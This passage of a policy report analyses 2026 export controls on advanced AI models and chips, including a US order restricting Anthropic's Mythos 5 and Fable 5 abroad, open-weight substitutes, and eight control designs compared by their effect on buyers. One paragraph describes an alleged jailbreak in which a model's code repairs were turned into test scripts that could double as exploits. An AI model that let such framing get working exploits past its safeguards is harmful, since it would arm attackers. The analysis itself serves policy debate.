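The June 2026 letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. When the government eased the order on 26 June, it approved over 100 "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*, also describes the recipients as American. The exemption extended to their foreign employees, so an Indian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, while an equally qualified engineer at an Indian power company could not.

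The immediate loss was smaller than the protests suggested. The letter did not cover Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 already passed risky security requests to the older Opus 4.8, which stayed available. What foreign defenders lost for 19 days was mainly Fable's help with ordinary programming, including fixing faulty code. Mythos 5 had far stronger security abilities, but few organisations anywhere had access to it.

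Security professionals objected mostly to the principle of the order. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift it. SC Media reported that more than 100 people in the field supported the letter. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders follow rules that attackers ignore, and that "our adversaries already have access" to comparable models. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states may regulate their companies but asked for a more transparent process.

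Moussouris also disputed the reason for the ban. By her account, relayed in Willison (2026), the alleged jailbreak consisted of asking the model to repair code and then turning the results into scripts that test the repairs. If she is right, the government treated routine defensive work as an attack, much as the 2013 definition could have done with Detours. Officials said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon. Both descriptions may refer to the same output, because a script that tests a repair can also demonstrate the flaw on any machine that lacks the repair.

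### What a country without access could use

A ministry denied access to Mythos in June could still use Anthropic's Claude Security, which uses the company's public models to scan code and suggest repairs, or an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. Automated tools for finding flaws also existed long before Mythos. CEPA cites estimates that Mythos does in hours what those tools do in weeks, and argues that at least four other countries have hacking abilities close to America's.

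By the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, a much closer substitute, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). American government testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models, which had improved in the meantime. Defenders in third countries, but also attackers, could now get roughly the abilities that Glasswing had reserved for its partners, without identifying themselves to Z.ai.

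China's draft export rules of October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. The draft's exemptions for published technology and online use also apply to security tools.

Under the draft, a Kenyan ministry that wanted to run a Chinese company's unpublished flaw-finding system on its own servers would have to wait for Beijing to approve a licence. It could use the same system online without one, but it would have to upload its code to the supplier, which would then learn where the code was weak. American online services pose the same problem. For a cautious buyer, the draft therefore restricts the safer way to use the tool.

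### Whether keeping the tools scarce protects anyone

The argument for restricting these models is that they find flaws faster than people can fix them. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the company, in a leaked draft announcement, warned of models that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can use a new flaw immediately, while a hospital has to wait for the fix and then install it. Giving software makers early access narrows that gap.

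The head start in this case lasted less than five months, and it was useful only as far as people repaired flaws during it. Foreign power companies and telecom operators have to do some of those repairs, so excluding them undermines its purpose. Anthropic's selection partly solved this by adding partners abroad, whereas the June letter sorted defenders by nationality. Keeping the model from attackers requires checking who users are and watching what they do, and a careful organisation in India can pass those checks as easily as one in Ohio.

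The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. It argues that governments should otherwise focus on repairing and strengthening systems, and notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

Third countries could lose more if access to the best models stays selective. Woodward and Rogoyski compare a state without such models to an underfunded organisation with old computers, which faces better-equipped attackers and cannot use the new defences. Security companies report that AI has cut the time to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. In 2025 a Google system found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before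 anyone exploited it.

Most successful break-ins rely on unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack in 2022, can install updates and change passwords without an American licence. Countries that have neglected these basic measures would probably gain more from adopting them than from access to Mythos.

### Whether AI safety tools are restricted today

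AI developers and their customers use evaluations to test what a model can do and what it refuses, monitoring software to detect misuse while it runs, and interpretability tools to explain its behaviour by examining its internal calculations. American export rules do not list any of these safety tools as a controlled category. Published material is exempt, so a university in São Paulo can download and run a public benchmark without an export licence. An American company can generally sell an unpublished monitoring program there without a licence, unless the buyer is on the Entity List or a rule on military use applies.

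Tests of hacking ability are the main exception. An unpublished evaluation kit that generates exploits and controls the machines it breaks into could fall under the 2021 rule, although the licence exception would still cover sharing it with a private laboratory in Brazil or Indonesia. An evaluator who is unsure of the rules may not share the kit, just as HP stayed away from the contest in Japan.

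The more serious limits are indirect. An interpretability researcher needs a model's weights, which the leading American companies keep private for their best models. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the abandoned Diffusion Rule's control on such weights remains in the regulations, but BIS does not enforce it. A foreign researcher can study the best Chinese models in far more depth than the best American ones, mainly because of the companies' choices about releasing weights. Tests that only involve asking a model questions and examining its answers depend on continued access to the model. In June, a foreign laboratory halfway through evaluating Fable would have had to stop.

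Access to computing power is another limit, because the November chip rule also applies to an Indonesian university that wants to import chips to study a large open model. But much interpretability research uses smaller models that run on a single machine.

The last limit is access to skilled people. The June letter went further than the 2021 rule because at first it applied even to foreign employees whose job was to make Anthropic's models safer. A ministry in a third country can download every public safety test for free and still have nobody who can run them or judge the results.

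## Which control designs keep buyers with careful suppliers

A government that restricts exports can refuse fewer buyers, make refused buyers less likely to switch suppliers, strengthen the safeguards on the sales it allows, or make it easier for lost buyers to return. Eight control designs do at least one of these things, and governments have tried most of them.

### Controls on uses and named users

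End-use controls and lists of named users are meant to refuse only the buyers who worry officials, rather than a whole country. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* argues for sorting AI models and hardware by risk and purpose. Military and surveillance systems would face strict limits, tools for medicine or disaster response would move more freely, and academic and open-source projects would be exempt.

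This works only if officials know who the buyer really is. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists smuggling, shipment through third countries and shell companies among the known ways around the chip controls. It describes BIS as understaffed and too focused on punishing violations after the fact. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls on the Commerce Department to start revoking Chinese firms' access to American chips they obtained unlawfully, and thinks the breach was probably large.

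The November 2026 chip rule requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower place in the American control system. A rule about particular customers can therefore become a rule about a whole country again, and a Malaysian hospital could face tighter controls because a Malaysian smuggler evaded them.

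### Conditional licences and the Gulf agreements

A conditional licence lets a buyer have a product in return for promises about how the buyer will protect or use it. The Gulf states have become the main testing ground. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes a deal under which Washington will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identity, and BIS will monitor compliance.

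If all of these chips were as fast as Nvidia's 2025 flagship, they would total 18 billion TPP, about 23 times the default three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a middle-tier country. Qatar did much better by bargaining than it would have under the general rule, but a state with less money and diplomatic weight may not be offered a bargain.

The United Arab Emirates got a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, is taking a similar approach, with plans for 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

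Non-aligned governments can see such conditions as foreign supervision. A requirement to guard a server room protects both buyer and seller, but a limit on dealings with China restricts the buyer's choice of trading partners. Lu and Winter-Levy recommend that Washington ask for only a few narrow commitments in return for its help: security standards for data centres, alignment with American export controls, and the removal of Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems. Of these, only the security standards deal solely with how the buyer runs its own facility.

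The published Qatari terms also protect the chips more than the people they might be used against. A police ministry could meet every term and still use the computing power to track journalists. Washington could ask for more while rivals have few chips to sell, but that advantage will shrink as Huawei's output grows.

### The hundred buyers again

In the invented example from the start, the careful supplier, A, lost 20 of its 70 buyers because of the control. Four of those 20 had been running A's product without adequate safeguards. Suppose the government had refused only those four, and one had gone to the rival, B, while the other three went without. The displacement rate would still be 25 percent, but the number of refused buyers would fall from 20 to 4.

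A conditional licence mainly changes q_A, the share of A's deployments with adequate safeguards. Suppose the same five buyers still move to B, but ten of the 15 who went without now accept A's conditions, which raise q_A from 80 to 90 percent.

| | Buyers of A | Buyers of B | Neither | Poorly safeguarded | Adequately safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 70 | 30 | 0 | 32 | 68 |
| Original control | 50 | 35 | 15 | 31 | 54 |
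| Refuse only the four careless buyers | 66 | 31 | 3 | 29 | 68 |
| Licence with conditions that protect the public | 60 | 35 | 5 | 27 | 68 |
| Licence with conditions against theft only | 60 | 35 | 5 | 33 | 62 |

Both designs keep all 68 adequately safeguarded deployments and have fewer poorly safeguarded ones than the original control. But the first design's result depends on officials refusing the right four buyers. If they chose the four at random, the expected number of poorly safeguarded deployments would be 31.8, almost the same as with no control.

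In the last row, the conditions stop chip theft but leave q_A at 80 percent. Poorly safeguarded deployments rise to 33, more than with no control, because five buyers still move to B and A's customers are no more careful than before. This row applies to the Gulf terms if they cover only security.

### Published criteria and guaranteed notice

Some buyers fear a sudden cut-off and look for another supplier before anyone refuses them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments which depend on foreign AI negotiate assurances like those they already seek for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies. The two also want customers to get notice and a transition period written into their contracts where they can.

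The June 2026 directive gave Anthropic's customers none of this. With 30 days' notice, the talks between Anthropic and the government would have finished before the 19-day shutdown began. Notice is risky in a real emergency, though, because it gives attackers the same 30 days. Rasser (2026) argues for an intermediate step in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Officials could, for example, make a developer block one kind of request immediately but give notice before cutting off everyone.

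The promise of continued service has to come from the government, because a supplier cannot guarantee a service that the law may force it to withdraw. A contract with Anthropic alone would therefore not have helped a French hospital in June. Even a government's promise may not convince buyers. Europe, for example, built its own satellite navigation system despite its alliance with the United States.

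Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes why buyers might doubt US assurances. President Trump scrapped the Diffusion Rule and relaxed controls on some advanced chips, but put a 25 percent tariff on them, while Congress worked on tighter rules. Chatham House concludes that middle powers should be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. A published rule that survived a change of administration would reassure them more than another statement of intent.

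### Triggers that end a control

A foreign-availability trigger lifts a control once buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere. The best-known attempt at one was Senator John McCain's PROTECT bill of 1999. Its main terms appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's record of a June 1999 hearing, *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002).

The bill would have immediately lifted export controls on encryption with keys of 64 bits or less, and allowed a broad group of users abroad to buy 128-bit products. It would also have let American firms export any strong product as soon as foreign products of the same strength were "generally available". This would have applied to encryption the kind of foreign-availability test that the President had exempted it from in 1996.

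Senator John Kerry, a co-sponsor, told the hearing he had hoped the existing controls would slow the spread of encryption and shape demand abroad, but had changed his mind as the foreign supply grew. The same day, researchers presented their 1999 survey of foreign encryption products. The survey contained no evidence of how many people used the products, but the bill's wording apparently did not require any. The bill never became law, but seven months after the hearing the government's own rules freed most of the same products from the controls.

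For chips, the outcome would depend on how availability is defined. A trigger based only on quality might soon open the market because of Huawei's best chip, but one that also counted quantity would not, because Huawei can fill so few orders abroad.

Who can get the substitute also matters. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer that withholds an AI model with both harmful and defensive uses. In the baseline case, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43. After one year, 61 percent of the attackers have found one, compared with 50 percent of the defenders. The figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate how a control can delay defenders longer than attackers. Commey adds that withholding may still be right, because an open release also helps casual criminals who would never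 have found a substitute.

A trigger can also reward the rival's progress. If it applied to sales to China, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips as soon as Huawei made comparable ones, so subsidising Huawei would help Beijing get both companies' chips. Limiting the trigger to third countries would remove that reward, but the control would still end late, because the rival must first have a product, and perhaps customers.

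### Joint controls and Pax Silica

A refused buyer can't switch if every capable supplier also refuses. Joint controls can therefore lower the displacement rate, but only if the suppliers that buyers would otherwise turn to take part. Most foreign encryption products in the 1990s came from countries friendly to Washington, so an agreement with those countries would have left buyers few substitutes. But Germany, one of them, preferred to sell. For AI models, the main rival supplier is China, and an agreement among American allies would not bind it.

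Joining allied export controls also costs some states more than others. The Netherlands, for instance, makes the most advanced chipmaking tools and loses sales when it restricts them. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge these uneven costs and offset them if it wants the controls to last.

Pax Silica, a set of economic security agreements that Washington began in 2025, offers partners something in return. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Faster trade could offset some of allies' lost sales, but it helps hedging states outside the group less.

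A successful joint control also leaves more buyers with nothing. If B had refused the 20 buyers in the example too, there would be 28 poorly safeguarded deployments instead of 32, but also 16 fewer with adequate safeguards.

### Exemptions for safety tools

The designs above are meant to keep buyers from moving to a less careful supplier. An exemption for safety tools can also help buyers who have already moved, by letting them still get tests, filters and security software from the supplier they left. The exemption raises q_B in the displacement calculation.

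Wassenaar members showed in 2017 that states can agree on such exemptions, at least for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to go further and preserve access for allied countries' national cybersecurity agencies, essential service operators and cyberattack response teams, even when developers restrict general access. A non-aligned state may need this access more than an ally does, since it has fewer other ways to get help.

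Commey's model gives a rough idea of how much an early start helps. Selected defenders benefit if they finish using the model to strengthen their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With a five-month head start and the baseline rate for attackers, defenders who need three months on average have a 71 percent chance. Those who need a year have only a 29 percent chance, and poorly staffed organisations in developing countries are probably in that group. An exemption without engineers to use it would therefore achieve little.

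The model doesn't account for recipients passing the tool on, which is the usual objection to exemptions. An attacker may also pose as a security company. Publishing a tool that only measures whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests is much less risky than sharing one that writes exploits, so an exemption could cover the first kind for everyone and require identity checks for the second.

### Checks built into chips

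Officials sometimes refuse a sale because they cannot tell where the goods will end up. If they could confirm where chips are, they might approve more sales. The Chip Security Act, which was going through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the message must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. Smugglers can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip that replies this fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in China.

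They could still steal the key, or keep the chip off the network and hope that nobody investigates why it doesn't respond. The check also shows only where the chip is, so a Chinese company that rents it in Malaysia would pass.

Checks on use are further from being ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. Cloud companies can already use their billing records for these checks, and software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work.

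Counting calculations inside the chip still needs research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. One proposal would scatter 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for the chips to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, the chips would therefore be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

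Some proposals would also make a chip stop working when its licence runs out. Under present controls, buyers keep the chips they already have, which is a good reason to own hardware. Buyers would lose that reason if Washington could switch their chips off, and cautious ones might turn to Huawei if they believed its chips had no such switch.

### The American AI Exports Program

A supplier state can also compete for buyers directly. The American AI Exports Program, which the administration now calls the American SI Exports Program, began with a 2025 executive order. It invites companies to form groups and offer foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) gives the program's aim as putting the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology,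 standards, and values".

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI Export Program by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, quotes a Commerce official saying this was three times the number expected. Officials also warned that they lacked the staff for the growing commercial diplomacy work.

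On 16 November the department named the first 33 groups. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will show the packages to foreign governments as a "menu". Chosen packages get faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for single deals. By early December the programme had produced a catalogue but no sales.

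A referral also offers a buyer much less help than a loan such as the one ZTE gave Ethiopia. Lu and Winter-Levy found the American export-credit bank's scheme for competing with China too small and inflexible to match Chinese support. They recommended more low-interest loans for data centres.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the programme for leaving companies to guess which countries and uses matter. Deals that need government support to go ahead often have no sustainable business behind them. Governments most want to hedge in the markets where China is a serious competitor. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest letting a foreign buyer describe what it needs and choose among competing American bids, so that it does not depend on one company.

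They also want Washington to favour uses that are hard to abandon. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* makes the point more bluntly: "Architecture carries policy." On this view, a health ministry that buys American systems also adopts American standards for privacy and accountability, and would struggle to reverse the choice. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) likewise describes the United States as exporting its security standards along with its technology. This is the same lock-in that American officials warn about with Huawei. Whether it benefits the ministry's patients depends on the standards and on whether the ministry can later switch suppliers.

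Promotion can also supply technology to abusive governments. Lu and Winter-Levy noted in 2025 that Washington had concentrated its efforts on "a handful of wealthy dictatorships". *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, lists export control, end use and cybersecurity among the programme's selection criteria. A reviewer could use the end-use criterion to reject bids that would enable surveillance of dissidents, but the wording does not require this. An American bid for Egypt's military and surveillance data centres could pass the security criteria and still do as much harm as the Chinese bid it replaced.

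Open models and training may do more for a hedging buyer than a package deal. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint statement in favour of open weights that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published in July 2026. A government that downloads an American open model gets the same independence as it would from a Chinese one. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open model to a national language in the single-digit millions of dollars, and independent testing and training at tens of millions a year. Malaysia's planned AI system costs far more, at $494 million. A supplier state that paid for the engineers would also address the shortage that makes exemptions for safety tools hard to use.

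### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it changes | Where governments have tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| End uses and named users | Number of buyers refused | Entity List, EU surveillance rule, November 2026 chip rule | Shell companies and smuggling |
| Conditional licences | Safeguards at the controlled supplier | Qatar, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Conditions may protect chips but not people, and may offend buyers |
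| Published criteria and notice | Switching out of fear | China's draft of October 2026, for criteria only | Emergencies, and promises a later government can break |
| Foreign-availability triggers | How long a refusal lasts | Older US export rules; the PROTECT bill, never enacted | Acts late and can reward the rival |
| Joint controls | Number of rivals to switch to | CoCom, Wassenaar | Missing suppliers, and more buyers left with nothing |
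| Safety-tool exemptions | Safeguards at both suppliers | Wassenaar changes of 2017 | Tools can reach attackers |
| Checks built into chips | Officials' confidence in approving sales | Mostly proposals | Years from readiness, and buyers may distrust them |
| Competing offer | Switching, and the return of lost buyers | American AI Exports Program | Little finance so far, and possible sales to abusive governments |

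Published criteria and exemptions for simple safety tests cost little and need no new technology, so a government could adopt both now. Conditional licences could have the largest effect on safeguards, but only if the supplier state asks for conditions that protect the public. The published Gulf terms include no such conditions. Most of the designs work best before a buyer has switched suppliers.

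### Armed drones and the return of lost buyers

Controls on AI are too new to show whether buyers come back after a government loosens them, but controls on armed drones have a longer record. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier states, members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The American Reaper exceeds both limits, and for years Britain was the only foreign country that flew armed Reapers.

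China does not belong to the regime, and in the 2010s Chinese makers sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Egypt and Jordan. Jordan is an unusually clear case of displacement. In 2014 Washington refused to sell it unarmed Predators, and Jordan bought armed Chinese CH-4s instead. Five years later it put them up for sale. United Nations experts reported that the Emirates flew Chinese drones in Libya despite an arms embargo. American drones have killed civilians too, so the safeguards differed mostly in the conditions each seller placed on use.

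In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the regime so that drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour no longer faced the presumption. Within months it approved the sale of up to 18 Reapers to the Emirates for about $3 billion. But in December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on the wider arms package, partly because of American restrictions on how it could use the equipment. In 2023 Kuwait and Saudi Arabia both ordered Turkish drones, which were cheaper and had become popular while the American restrictions were in force.

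Qatar, which had already bought Turkish drones, agreed in 2025 to buy American ones for nearly $2 billion. Loosening the control therefore helped win at least one wealthy buyer, about five years later. It did not remove the price gap or the conditions that had put off the Emirates. By 2025, American makers also had to compete with two established rivals instead of one.
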